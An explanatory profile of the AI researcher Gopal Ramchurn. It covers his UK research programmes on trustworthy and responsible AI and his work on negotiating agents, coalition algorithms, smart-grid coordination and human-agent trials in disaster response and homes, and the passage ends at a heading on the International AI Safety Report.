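# Gopal Ramchurn on responsible AI and the International AI Safety Report

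## Ramchurn's career and the two programmes he has led

Sarvapali Ramchurn, who goes by Gopal, is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Southampton in England. He is chief executive of Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded programme that pays for research on building and governing AI so that it benefits people. He has also served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of advanced AI by about 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He researches software that makes decisions on people's behalf and how people can work with it without losing control of it.

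Much of Ramchurn's influence on British AI policy comes from his posts. Since 2020 he has led two national programmes backed by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research. The first was a £12 million hub on trustworthy autonomous systems, and the second is Responsible AI UK, which started with £31 million. Responsible AI UK gives grants to teams at other universities, which makes him a funder as well as a researcher. It also responds to government consultations in its own name. In *Responsible AI UK response to the DSIT's call for evidence*, for example, Ramchurn, Neff and colleagues (2026) answered the science department's questions about the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for trying out AI products under relaxed rules.

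### From negotiating programs to a chair in AI

Ramchurn went to school in Mauritius and studied information systems engineering at Imperial College London from 1998 to 2001. He then moved to Southampton for a doctorate, which he dates to 2001–2004 in the CV he wrote for a science outreach site (Ramchurn, in *Gopal Ramchurn*). He was drawn there by a group working on agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions towards a goal with some independence. A simple example is a thermostat that learns when a household is usually at home and decides when to start the heating.

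A multi-agent system consists of several agents, with shared or competing goals, whose choices affect one another. Suppose every electric car in a street has a program that picks the cheapest hour to charge. If all the cars charge at two in the morning, they may overload the local cable, so each program has to account for what the others will do. Ramchurn's thesis was about agents that bargain without knowing whether the other side will keep to the agreement. Spain's national research council published it as a book, *Multi-Agent Negotiation Using Trust and Persuasion* (Ramchurn, 2005). In the foreword, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings called it the "most solid attempt to date" to model trust as the degree to which partners stray from what they agreed. They had worked with Ramchurn for three years, so their praise is not independent.

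He stayed at Southampton, as a research fellow until 2007, a senior research fellow until 2009 and a lecturer after that. He spent these years on large projects about software agents. *Sarvapali D. (Gopal) Ramchurn*, an entry in the business directory The Org, links him to one called ALADDIN. He also worked on disaster response, using a simulation that let researchers look for better routes for emergency vehicles crossing a city at different speeds. As a lecturer he spent most of his research time on ORCHID, a programme about groups of people and software agents working together, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. His work for it included apps that showed people where their household energy went, and software for teams of drones photographing a large area.

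Ramchurn was an associate professor when the insurer AXA gave him €250,000 for work on responsible AI. The award came before June 2020, because the university was calling him professor by then. According to AXA Research Fund's *Paving the way for the development of responsible AI*, he was only the second UK-based academic to win its support in that field. He planned to design systems that give the user control when it matters most and otherwise handle the complicated decisions themselves. He also wanted to record which decisions the person made and which the machine made, so that someone could later work out who was accountable.

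### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

That month UKRI chose Southampton to host the centre of a £33 million programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes autonomous systems as technologies that sense their surroundings, adapt as they learn, and make decisions with little or no human direction. A trustworthy one also behaves in a way that gives people good reason to rely on it. In an interview for Connected Places Catapult's *Meet the Academic building trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ramchurn gave the everyday example of London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains run automatically. He said passengers did not always feel safe in them at first but generally do now.

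The example also shows why the programme needed more than engineers, since people can fear a safe train or feel relaxed about a dangerous machine. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, from Horizon, a research institute at the University of Nottingham, accordingly set out to judge such systems both by formal assurance and certification and by the more subjective views of users, industry and the public. Trust in this second sense is an attitude that people take towards a machine, whereas in Ramchurn's doctorate it was a number that one program calculated about another. A good method for calculating that number does not automatically help with people's attitudes.

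The Hub opened in September 2020 with teams from Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London and more than 60 outside partners. It had £12 million of the programme's £33 million. It mainly coordinated the programme, connecting its research centres, known as nodes, and representing it at home and abroad. The programme planned seven nodes, though the University of Southampton later put the number at six. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* names one on functionality, led by Shane Windsor at the University of Bristol, and another on governance and regulation. In a further round, UKRI (2021) offered £3 million for up to four projects on responsibility for autonomous systems, each running for 30 months from January 2022. These grants belonged to the wider programme, which EPSRC managed, so it would be wrong to credit Ramchurn with choosing or running all the research.

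In 2024, the Hub ran a residency on health equity in AI decisions, where researchers met to form joint projects. The residency was part of a partnership with Good Systems, a research programme at the University of Texas at Austin. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper by Responsible AI UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association, draws together lessons from the British programme and its French counterpart, Confiance.ai.

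The programme seems to have wound down in 2024. The responsibility grants were due to finish mid-year, and the security node, TAS-S (2024), issued its final report in October.

### Responsible AI UK

By then Ramchurn was already running what was effectively its successor, Responsible AI UK, which had begun work on 1 May 2023. The government announced the money on 14 June at London Tech Week. The Southampton consortium's £31 million is by far the largest item in the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*.

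Responsible AI, as the programme uses the term, means designing, evaluating, regulating and operating AI so that it benefits people and someone answers for its effects. Take software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Using it responsibly would mean testing it for mistakes before a hospital relies on it, telling patients that it is listening, and having a named clinician check what it wrote. The scope is wider than that of the earlier programme, since this software does not need to act on its own to do harm. (Responsible AI UK is in fact funding a study of such tools with an NHS trust in South Warwickshire.)

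The programme's budget is given as both £31 million and £35 million, and both figures are right. University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) reports that UKRI added £4 million to the original £31 million, which makes the £35 million given in Responsible AI UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024), the programme's first annual report. The programme's length is less clear. The university gave it as four years, but King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives five. Five looks more likely, because at least one of the largest projects started in 2024 and has a four-year term, which would take it into 2028.

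Most of the money goes on research. The three biggest awards, about £3.5 million each, went to the "keystone" projects. The smallest went to 11 teams, which shared just under £200,000 in January 2026. Awards between these sizes fund partnerships with foreign universities, projects to put existing research to use, and smaller studies led by the programme's own postdoctoral researchers.

One of the keystone projects is PROBabLE Futures, led by the legal scholar Marion Oswald at Northumbria University, which studies AI in policing and the courts. Many of the tools used there produce probabilities. A face recognition system, for example, gives a degree of likeness between two images. An officer who uses it every day may understand that, but the result then goes to prosecutors, a court and perhaps a probation service, where people may take a likely match for a certain one. Oswald's team follows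 the use of AI through all these stages. It has produced a checklist for police forces and collected mock-trial studies of how uncertain AI evidence affects proceedings.

Simone Stumpf at the University of Glasgow leads another, on auditing AI for harm. Audits have mostly been done by specialists, who may not know what a mistake would mean for the people it affects. Her team is building tools that will let people with no background in AI take part in an audit and look for bias or invented information.

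The other strands are much smaller. For skills, Responsible AI UK gave around £500,000 in 2024 to projects such as classroom materials for teachers and a course on AI for lawyers. For enterprise, it awarded more than £300,000 to fellows turning research into products and ran a six-month course for start-ups that ended with a demonstration day in March 2026. Its policy and public engagement work includes white papers, replies to consultations and surveys. In one survey of 2,055 UK adults, run with King's College London, Responsible AI UK (2026) found that 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI.

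### What the programmes have achieved

Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives totals from Researchfish, the system in which British grant-holders record the results of their grants. As of August 2025, these included 157 publications, 36 influences on policy, 432 engagement activities and 103 collaborations. By November 2026, Responsible AI UK's home page listed 345 publications, although the two counts may follow different rules.

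These numbers are good evidence that the programme has been busy and that its researchers have had access to officials. But a total of 36 policy influences does not show whether any rule or decision changed as a result, or whether anyone was better off. Some of the descriptions also show activity rather than effect. Responsible AI UK credits PROBabLE Futures with "exceptional policy influence", and supports this with a list of the committees, ministries and inspectors to which the team gave evidence. Giving evidence is a necessary step, but officials may not act on it. The amount of further funding is also uncertain. The Researchfish total is £1.9 million, while the programme's own estimate in the same annual report is at least £3 million.

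Neither of Ramchurn's programmes appears to have a published independent evaluation of its own. The closest available are two evaluations of the Strategic Priorities Fund, which paid for the autonomous systems programme. UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund interim impact evaluation* (2023) found that programmes under the fund were generating research outputs at the same rate as UKRI's wider portfolio or a lower one. The consultancy Technopolis and its partners completed the *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) in April 2026. Both evaluations assess the whole fund, and an average over many programmes is weak evidence about any one of them. They do not cover Responsible AI UK, which is funded by the Technology Missions Fund.

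A broader review suggests that the problem they set out to tackle is still there. *Shaping responsible innovation through AI* (Chen, Acur and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects involving AI. Concerns such as privacy, fairness and transparency were becoming more visible, but remained "unevenly embedded". Responsible AI UK did not run those projects, so the finding does not count against it, but it gives some indication of how far the programme's ideas still have to spread within publicly funded research.

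### Posts and business interests in late 2026

Ramchurn still held his chair and the post of chief executive of Responsible AI UK in the second half of 2026. It is doubtful that he still directs the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub. Responsible AI UK's staff page listed him as its director in August 2026, but AI Standards Hub's *Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn* describes that role in the past tense, which fits better with the programme's end in 2024.

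He also co-founded Empati, a start-up, and is its co-chief executive according to Responsible AI UK. Empati's business has apparently shifted or broadened over time, since Connected Places Catapult describes it as real-time carbon accounting for electricity and Responsible AI UK describes it as technology for green hydrogen. According to The Org, he has chaired a second start-up, Sentient Sports, since June 2020. It sells AI simulations that help teams with decisions such as player selection. At the university he co-directs the Shell-Southampton Centre for Maritime Futures, and he has worked with clients in defence and energy.

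Ramchurn has a stake in companies that build AI, so readers may want to weigh these ties when he speaks about how far to trust or restrict it. Shell and AXA were also partners of the Hub, and AXA had already paid for his own research. UKRI wanted industry involved, and the university named the partners openly. Still, the arrangement gave some companies hoping to use autonomous systems a place in the national effort to decide what makes such systems trustworthy.

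## Research tested by theory and simulation

Much of Ramchurn's research is about programs that interact with other programs. He and his co-authors could test it without recruiting participants, by proving theorems, running simulations or using data from past events. This gave them precise results, and they could run the same encounter thousands of times under different conditions.

### Bargaining with promises

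In his doctoral work on bargaining, Ramchurn was particularly interested in agents that meet more than once. Most bargaining programs of the time treated each deal separately. *Negotiating using rewards* (Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues, 2007) gave agents a way to trade one deal off against the next. Suppose a buyer wants a red car and the seller has too many blue ones. The seller can promise her at least 10% off yearly servicing if she takes a blue car at full price. He clears his stock and gets his money now, and she saves later. The buyer can also ask for such a promise.

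The program treats a promise as a limit on what it can demand in the next negotiation. If the servicing price could have been anything up to £300, a 10% discount caps it at £270. The cap benefits the buyer and narrows the range of prices left to negotiate.

The agent chooses a promise using utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for it. It adds the utility of the current deal to the utility it expects from the next one, discounted for the delay. It then searches for combinations of offer and promise that reach its target, and picks the one that concedes most on the issues it estimates matter most to the other side.

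The experiment used populations of 80 agents. Pairs of agents bargained over four issues, and if they reached a deal they bargained a second time. Agents using standard tactics without promises needed 547 offers on average to reach agreement, and they failed in 13% of encounters. Adding promises to these tactics cut the average to 58 offers. The new tactic, which chooses the offer and the promise together, always reached a deal and needed 26 offers, so most of the reduction came from adding promises.

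Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the two sides' combined utility rose by about 10%, from 1.84 to 2.02. The abstract reports a 26% improvement "in the utility of deals that are made", but that figure includes failed negotiations, counted as zero. The rest of the improvement came from fewer negotiations breaking down.

### Working out whom to trust

The negotiation experiments assumed that agents carried out their deals, but a seller may not honour a promised discount. Models of trust deal with that case, and Ramchurn had already helped to build one. *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation* (Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that a partner will cooperate even when it would gain by letting the other side down.

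The model draws on two kinds of evidence. One is an agent's own past dealings with a supplier, which give it "confidence". For each issue, the agent compares what the supplier agreed to with what it delivered and measures the difference in utility. Issues are rated separately because a supplier may keep to its prices but deliver late. The ratings can overlap, so a supplier might count as "good" on price to a degree of 0.6 and "average" to a degree of 0.25. The agent uses these ratings to work out the range of results it should expect. It also accounts for things the contract leaves out, such as a local custom of gift-wrapping goods.

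Reputation, the second kind, comes from the experience of other agents. Both kinds measure how reliably a partner does what it says, so the agent can merge them, for example with a weighted average. If an agent's own experience gives a supplier 0.8 out of 1, other agents' reports give it 0.5, and the agent puts 70% of the weight on its own experience, the combined score is 0.71. An agent that has never dealt with the supplier has only the reports. The resulting score affects which partner the agent chooses and how many guarantees it asks for in the contract.

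Reputation can mislead because other agents may lie, or a cheat may leave the system and return under a new name. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) therefore distinguished trust in an individual, which rests on evidence about a particular partner, from trust in a system, whose rules give everyone a reason to behave well. An agent that trusts the system needs to know much less about each partner.

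One of their examples is the Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If a collector values a lamp at £100 and bids that much, and the next bid is £80, she wins and pays £80. Bidding £90 would not have lowered her price, and it could have lost her the lamp to someone who bid £95. She does best by bidding what the lamp is worth to her, whether or not she is honest. But only the auctioneer sees all the bids, and he could invent one of £99 to raise her price. An open auction makes that harder, though it also lets bidders hide how much they would have paid. Rules can rarely remove every reason to cheat, so Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings saw the two kinds of trust as complementary. Ramchurn later used the word more broadly in public.

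### Dividing agents into teams

Even agents that deal honestly with each other have to settle who should work with whom. Researchers call a team formed for a particular purpose a coalition. Each possible team is given a value, such as the number of parcels it could deliver in a day. The task is to divide all the agents into teams so that the total value is as high as possible. This soon becomes very hard as the number of agents grows, because four agents can be divided in 15 ways but 20 can be divided in about 52 trillion.

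*An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014), by lead author Talal Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, presents a way to find the best coalition structure while skipping most of the possibilities. The paper first appeared in a journal in 2009. The defence company BAE Systems and EPSRC jointly funded the work through the ALADDIN project.

The algorithm sorts the divisions by the sizes of the teams in them. With four agents there are five patterns, from one team of four to four agents working alone. Suppose the agents are delivery vans called A, B, C and D, with these invented values:

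- **One van:** A 20, B 30, C 25, D 35
- **Two vans:** AB 60, AC 70, AD 90, BC 80, BD 95, CD 75
- **Three vans:** ABC 110, ABD 120, ACD 125, BCD 115
- **All four:** 150

For each pattern, the algorithm calculates an upper bound, a total that no division of that pattern can exceed. For each team in the pattern, it takes the highest value of any team that size, then adds these values without checking whether the same van appears twice. The best pair is worth 95 and the best single van 35, so a pair and two single vans can be worth at most 95 + 35 + 35 = 165. No real division reaches this sum, because it counts van D three times, but it is very quick to calculate.

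The algorithm also calculates the average value of the divisions in each pattern. It doesn't need to list the divisions, because the average for a pattern is the sum of the averages for its team sizes.

| Team sizes | Number of divisions | Upper bound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 160 | 145 |
| 2 + 2 | 3 | 190 | 156.7 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 | 165 | 133.3 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 140 | 110 |

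The best division in a pattern is worth at least as much as the average one, so some division into two pairs is worth at least 156.7. A single team of four can be worth at most 150 and four separate vans at most 140, so both of those patterns can be ruled out immediately.

The next step is to search the pattern with the highest upper bound, which is two pairs. AB with CD gives 135, AC with BD gives 165, and AD with BC gives 170. Neither of the remaining patterns can reach 170, since their upper bounds are 160 and 165. The answer is therefore AD and BC, and proving it required checking only three of the 15 divisions. A program that started by picking the most valuable pair, BD, would have ended up with 165.

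The published algorithm has another shortcut. While reading in the values, it can find the best division into one or two teams and add up the value of everyone working alone. With four agents, that leaves only the 2 + 1 + 1 pattern to judge by its bound. The bounds matter much more in larger problems. With 24 agents, there are about 440 quadrillion possible divisions, which fall into 1,575 patterns.

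If the algorithm cannot discard a pattern, it searches the divisions that fit it, building each one team at a time. At every step it adds the value of the teams chosen so far to the most that the remaining teams could be worth. If the total cannot beat the best division found so far, the algorithm skips every division that would complete that set of teams.

Rahwan and colleagues compared their algorithm with the fastest existing method that guarantees the best answer. In the best case, with 27 agents, theirs took 0.175% of the time, or about 570 times faster, though they estimated the older method's time from runs with up to 25 agents. In the worst case, with 16 agents, theirs was 1.7 times faster. The abstract links the 0.175% to the hardest type of test data, but the detailed results give it for a much easier type, in which team values are spread evenly over a range.

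They proved that the usual test data made divisions into a few large teams more likely to be best, which could make some algorithms look better than they were. They then designed a replacement without this bias, and their own algorithm ran slowest on it. They could have reported only the easier tests, so including this one makes the comparison more convincing.

The algorithm is also "anytime", meaning that someone can stop it early and still get a usable answer with a guarantee of how good it is. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, how much any algorithm must search before it can give such a guarantee. With 25 agents, their method could guarantee less than 10% of the best possible value at the point where the new one could guarantee about 40%. The new algorithm then took about 250 seconds, in the worst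 case, to find a division guaranteed to be worth over 90% of the best.

The algorithm still has to read a value for every possible team. For 27 agents that means about 134 million values, and each extra agent doubles the number. Rahwan and Jennings later combined the algorithm with the older method, but the hybrid needed just as many values.

### Rescue teams with deadlines

The delivery vans in the example could join any team immediately, but a fire crew has to cross the city first and may arrive too late. Emergencies also usually outnumber crews, so teams have to form, finish a job and split up again. In *Decentralised Coordination in RoboCup Rescue*, Ramchurn, Farinelli and colleagues (2010) worked on this problem using a simulated city after a disaster. Their agents coordinated without a central controller, which is useful if a disaster cuts communications, and the method found better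 solutions than other decentralised methods.

Ramchurn returned to the problem ten years later with Luca Capezzuto and Danesh Tarapore. *Anytime and Efficient Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn, 2020) describes a method for a small number of cooperative agents with many tasks. Capezzuto and colleagues compared it with an earlier algorithm that looks ahead to see how each choice affects later tasks. The new method completed up to 20% more tasks and was up to 10,000 times faster. Against an improved version of the earlier algorithm, it completed at most 10% more tasks.

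### Homes that react to the same price

In rescue work the agents share a goal, but households that buy electricity each want to cut their own bills. If their programs all start the washing machines at the cheapest hour, the peak moves to that hour and may be higher than before, as with the electric cars that all charge at two in the morning.

In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2011), Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues had each home adapt its schedule to the price instead of moving straight to the cheapest hour. Suppose the cheapest hour is two o'clock and only a few homes change their plans each day. As they move, demand and the price at two o'clock rise a little, so the next few homes may choose three o'clock instead. Demand gradually spreads out until no home can save much by moving again, and the homes never have to tell each other their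 plans.

The agents in the simulation also weighed cost against comfort. An agent could delay a home's washing machine, but every half-hour of delay counted against the saving. The agents did not reschedule lighting or cooking. Loads that a program could reschedule made up only about 20% of household electricity use in Britain at the time.

The researchers simulated 5,000 agents, using the average pattern of demand in Britain's 26 million homes. Peak household demand fell by up to 17% and carbon emissions by up to 6%. The benefits remained when they added more electric heating, which matters because heat pumps will raise demand. They also found that a household always gained by letting its agent manage these machines, even as more of its neighbours did the same.

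Home batteries raise a similar problem, since they may all charge at the same hour, when electricity is cheap. In *Decentralised Control of Micro-Storage in the Smart Grid*, Voice, Vytelingum, Ramchurn and colleagues (2011) used British grid data to test a way of coordinating the batteries. Consumers whose batteries held an average of 10 kilowatt-hours saved up to 16% on their energy costs.

### Picking footballers and tactics

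Ramchurn used fantasy football to compare an agent with people without running a trial. In fantasy football, players pick a squad of real footballers within a budget and score points for what those footballers do in real matches. Picking a squad is another problem of building the best team, except that nobody knows the values in advance. In 2012 Tim Matthews, Ramchurn and Georgios Chalkiadakis presented an agent that estimated how each footballer would perform, updated its estimates after each round of matches and planned its transfers ahead. Its score ranked in about the top 1% against those of some 2.5 million human players.

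Ranking in the top 1% of human players is stronger evidence than beating another algorithm, because the players chose their own squads and the points came from real matches. Many of those players were probably casual, though, so the ranking does not show that the agent was as good as the best of them.

In 2020 Ryan Beal, Chalkiadakis, Timothy Norman and Ramchurn modelled the tactics of real teams by treating a match as a two-stage game. Before kick-off, each side chooses its formation and style without knowing what the other will do, and during the match it can change tactics as the score changes. The researchers tested the model on past matches and found that its recommendations raised a team's estimated chance of winning.

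That estimate is harder to check than a fantasy football score. Researchers can test the model's predictions against past games, but they can't replay a match with a different formation to see whether the team would have won. The work is also close to the business of Ramchurn's start-up, Sentient Sports.

### What the tests take for granted

The coalition algorithm finds the best division for the values it receives, but it cannot check whether those values are right. In the delivery example, an error of only six points in the value of BD would be enough to change the answer. The algorithm also assumes that a team's value stays the same however the other agents divide, which would be wrong if two teams of vans were competing for the same customers.

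The work also assumes honesty. If each van belonged to a different firm, its owner might exaggerate what it could do to join a better team. The negotiation experiments avoided a similar problem by having every agent keep its promises. In their survey, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings criticised other researchers' models of how agents learn to cooperate for relying on simulations with "very strict assumptions and settings", a criticism that also applies to much of Ramchurn's own work from these years.

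The energy results depend on how people behave at home. The model assumes that a four-hour delay to a wash is exactly twice as annoying as a two-hour delay. A real person may not mind either delay until she needs a clean shirt for work, and then she may switch the program off. If enough people did that, the 17% cut in peak demand would shrink, but Ramchurn and his colleagues could not estimate by how much from the simulation. They needed evidence from people, and they went on to run trials with households and disaster responders.

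## Research tested with people and in the field

Most of Ramchurn's trials with people grew out of the ORCHID programme. *Human-Agent Collectives* (Jennings, Moreau and colleagues, 2014), a review article he co-wrote, sets out the idea behind the programme. A human-agent collective is a group of people and software agents in which the lead can pass between them as the task changes. When someone drives with a navigation app, for example, the driver chooses the destination, the app gives the directions, and the driver overrules it when a road is closed.

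Jennings and colleagues described four problems researchers would have to solve before larger collectives could work. Their main example is the aftermath of a natural disaster, when rescue crews, aid organisations, local volunteers and drones all gather information about where help is needed.

One problem, which they call flexible autonomy, is deciding whether people or agents should be in charge at any moment. A team of drones might photograph a district by itself, with orders not to disturb anyone until it has finished. If one drone then has to manoeuvre in a tight space to view a building, it might ask a person for help. Later, with hundreds of responders involved, the coordinators may leave most of the planning to agents but step in when the agents fail to allow for a crew's tiredness.

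Teams also have to form and break up quickly, which is known as "agile teaming". Each morning the responders register what they can do and what equipment they have. A person or an agent proposes a plan, and the responders can accept it, add a stop on the way or argue that another job matters more. The plan changes again when a drone runs out of power. Ramchurn's coalition algorithms assumed that the value of every team was known, but in a disaster nobody knows this. The decentralised methods available in 2014 could coordinate tens of participants, while a disaster might involve thousands. People also tend to prefer stable teams, so an algorithm that keeps reshuffling them would go against that preference.

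Volunteers may stop helping or help only in their own streets. Incentive engineering means designing rewards that encourage people to do what the whole effort needs, such as extra credit for urgent work in other areas. A scheme that succeeds in one setting can fail in another. In the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge, a contest to find balloons around the United States, the winning team rewarded people for finding balloons and for recruiting others. Essentially the same scheme attracted very few volunteers to the MyHeartMap Challenge, which appealed mostly to people's wish to help save heart attack patients.

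The remaining problem is keeping track of where information came from. Two weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident, local people had set up more than 500 Geiger counters and were uploading the readings. A coordinator who keeps a crew out of a street because of one reading needs to know who took it and how. Jennings and colleagues wanted an "accountable information infrastructure" that recorded where both data and decisions came from, so people could later work out why a rescue had gone well or badly. But people's actions are difficult to record, and a complete history soon becomes too detailed for anyone to read.

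### Disaster exercises

AtomicOrchid turned part of this scenario into a game played outdoors. In the game, a satellite with radioactive fuel has crashed, and players have to complete rescue tasks. Each task needs two players with particular roles, such as a medic and a firefighter to move a casualty. A planning agent works out who should pair up and where they should go, then sends instructions to their mobile phones. If a player rejects an instruction, the agent has to plan again.

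In *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) compared this agent with a system in which people did all the coordinating themselves. Commanders who had the agent took a more supervisory role and could ask it for a plan. People completed more tasks and worked more efficiently with the agent. Because the trials compared two whole ways of working, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better plans and how much from giving the commanders less to do.

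Ramchurn and colleagues also warned that this flexibility could lead to poor performance if unchecked. For example, if a medic has almost reached a casualty when her partner rejects the job, the agent may give her a new partner and send her somewhere else, wasting her walk. If enough players reject jobs, the team may never carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Removing the right to refuse would cause a different problem, since a player can see obstacles the agent doesn't know about, such as a locked gate.

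In 2015, Ramchurn, Joel Fischer and colleagues tested a similar division of work in the laboratory with 40 people who supervised several drones on search tasks. The environment was stable in some tests, while in others drones could drop out partway through. The researchers compared assigning every drone by hand with a shared system, in which an algorithm proposed assignments and the person could change them. The shared system reduced people's workload and helped them perform better when they had to replan. One would expect an algorithm to help most with replanning, because losing one drone can mean reconsidering what all the others should do.

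Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues combined these pieces into one system, HAC-ER, in *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives*. It used machine learning to combine reports from the public and from trusted organisations into a picture of what was happening. People and agents used this picture to direct drones and plan ground crews' work. The system also recorded where its information came from.

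The researchers tested each part against more conventional methods and evaluated the system as a whole. Testing the parts separately makes it easier to see which ones work, but mistakes in one part can carry over to the next. If the reports place a collapsed school on the wrong street, even a very good planner will send the crew to the wrong place.

All these results come from games, laboratory studies and system tests, and none of the comparisons took place in a real emergency. A firefighter whose life depends on an instruction may question it much more than a player does, or may have no time to question it. The trials can help find faults in how people and agents work together, but they can't show that the agents would save lives.

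### Agents in the home

The household trials had lower stakes but were closer to ordinary life. They also examined how people would react when a program tried to change the time of their washing, a question the studies of simulated homes had left open.

In *Doing the Laundry with Agents*, Costanza, Fischer and colleagues gave ten households a booking system called Agent B for at least a month. Electricity prices in the trial changed every 15 minutes, based on real data on wind and national demand. People booked a time for each wash, and the agent charged a virtual battery beforehand when electricity was cheap. Each participant started with £50, paid for washes out of it and kept whatever was left, while the household's real bill did not change.

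Participants booked 77% of their washes, on average about 26 hours ahead. This suited some of them. One student used to discover at bedtime that he had no clean clothes, and he now planned his washing for the morning. Others struggled, including a man who worked from home and normally did his washing whenever the sun came out. A mother put off washing her curtains on a good drying day because the price was high, without knowing whether the weather would last. The simulation had treated a delay as a steadily growing annoyance, but in these homes the inconvenience of waiting depended on the weather, the family and who needed which clothes.

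When the price of a booked wash rose, the agent sometimes offered a cheaper time, which the user could accept with a one-word text reply. Nobody accepted an offer, though some participants moved their washes after an alert to a time they chose themselves. Most also thought the bookings were for organising their own laundry, not realising that the agent needed them to schedule battery charging.

The next trials let an agent make a financial decision. In *Tariff Agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015) tested a program that compared electricity tariffs each day and could switch to the one it predicted would be cheapest. They measured each home's real electricity use but invented the tariffs, and participants kept what was left of a budget, as in the laundry trial.

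In the first trial, a standard tariff charged 15p per unit of electricity. The riskiest alternative charged 3p for units covered by wind power and 23p for the rest. A household using ten units would pay £1.50 on the standard tariff. It would pay £1.10 on the risky one if wind covered six units, but £1.90 if wind covered only two. The agent therefore had to forecast both the wind and the household's consumption. It predicted that consumption would match the previous day's, though users could correct the estimate if they were going away or planning a lot of washing.

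The agent had three levels of autonomy. It could suggest a switch by text and wait for a "Yes", switch by itself and text a confirmation, or switch without sending one. All users started on the first setting and could change it at any time.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 42 days |
| Participants | 10 | 12 |
| Chose automatic switching with a text | 5 | 4 |
| Chose automatic switching without a text | 0 | 0 |
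| Suggestions sent by text | 15 | 139 |
| Share of these accepted | 66% | 38% |

The two automatic settings differed only in the confirmation. So the people who chose automatic switching were willing to let the agent decide, but all of them wanted to be told about the decision. One said the text made her feel in control. Another took it as a reminder to check whether the next day's estimate was right.

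The fall in acceptance from 66% to 38% is partly due to how the researchers counted, so it overstates any loss of confidence. The 38% figure excludes 49 suggestions that people in the second trial accepted on the website before the agent had sent a text. With those included, they followed a little over half of its suggestions. Alan and colleagues had also removed wind power from the tariffs by then, because some participants had stayed on wind tariffs for environmental reasons even when these cost more.

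In the second trial, the agent identified the cheapest tariff 65% of the time. The tariffs people ended up with, whether they or the agent had chosen them, were the cheapest 61% of the time, so overruling the agent did not improve the choice on average. Giving the agent an estimate may have helped, since 85 of the 110 occasions when people did so (77%) led to the right tariff. But people probably gave estimates when they knew something unusual was coming, so those days are not directly comparable with the rest.

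Participants mostly blamed themselves when the agent chose badly. One said it was her mistake for not telling it about a change in her plans, and another began to trust the machine more than himself. Alan and colleagues saw this as promising, because people who share the blame may keep working with a system instead of abandoning it. It is also a little worrying, because participants were taking responsibility for errors that a better program might have avoided. The agent was using a very crude forecast, although several participants believed it was learning their habits. The record of decisions that Ramchurn later planned in his AXA project would help to establish what went wrong in such cases, since people's sense of responsibility is a poor guide to it.

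Alan and colleagues concluded that users should be able to step in whenever they like, without waiting for the system to ask. They also argued that letting people adjust the agent's autonomy helped keep them engaged and made them feel responsible. This is plausible, but everyone in both trials had adjustable autonomy, so there was no comparison group with a fixed setting. Some of what looks like a wish for control may also just be people keeping the default settings. Eight of the 12 people in the second trial never changed the starting autonomy setting, and all 12 kept the default of a daily report, although people in the first trial had said they might want fewer.

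The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, and almost all had more education than average, so they were not typical of the public. The researchers interviewed only one person in each home, leaving out flatmates and partners who also used the electricity. In the second trial, most participants said they would want the government or an independent body to run such a system. The university's name may therefore have made them trust the agent more than they would trust one from an energy company.

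In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues tested three thermostat designs in 30 UK households over a month. All three adjusted the heating to the household's preferences and to changing prices. People again formed different ideas of what the system was doing and used it in different ways. Thirty homes are enough to reveal such misunderstandings but too few to estimate how common they would be across the country.

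### From single-purpose agents to language models

Tariff Agent chose from a short list of tariffs, and the user learned by text the next day how much the choice had saved or lost. An agent built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and its user may not find out so quickly whether it did them well.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He (2025) studied 248 people using such agents for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment, and users could be involved at either stage. This worked well when the plan was good and the user took part in carrying it out where necessary. But plans that merely looked plausible could easily lead people to misjudge how much to trust the agent.

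Ramchurn and his colleagues' case for letting people step in seems to apply to these agents too, but there is less reason to expect that people will step in at the right moments. Tariff Agent's users could check its forecast against what they intended to do that weekend, while a user given an agent's well-written plan for an unfamiliar task has much less to check it against.

The newer agents also have a wider reach. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, a 2026 field study, covers an agent that worked in the group chats, code repositories and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Team members could restrict its access to files much as they would a colleague's. Over five months it gave more than 11,000 responses, an average of only a few a day for each team. People could easily read that many messages, but checking a change to a program takes far more work than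 checking yesterday's electricity bill.

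## Public statements on AI risk and the International AI Safety Report

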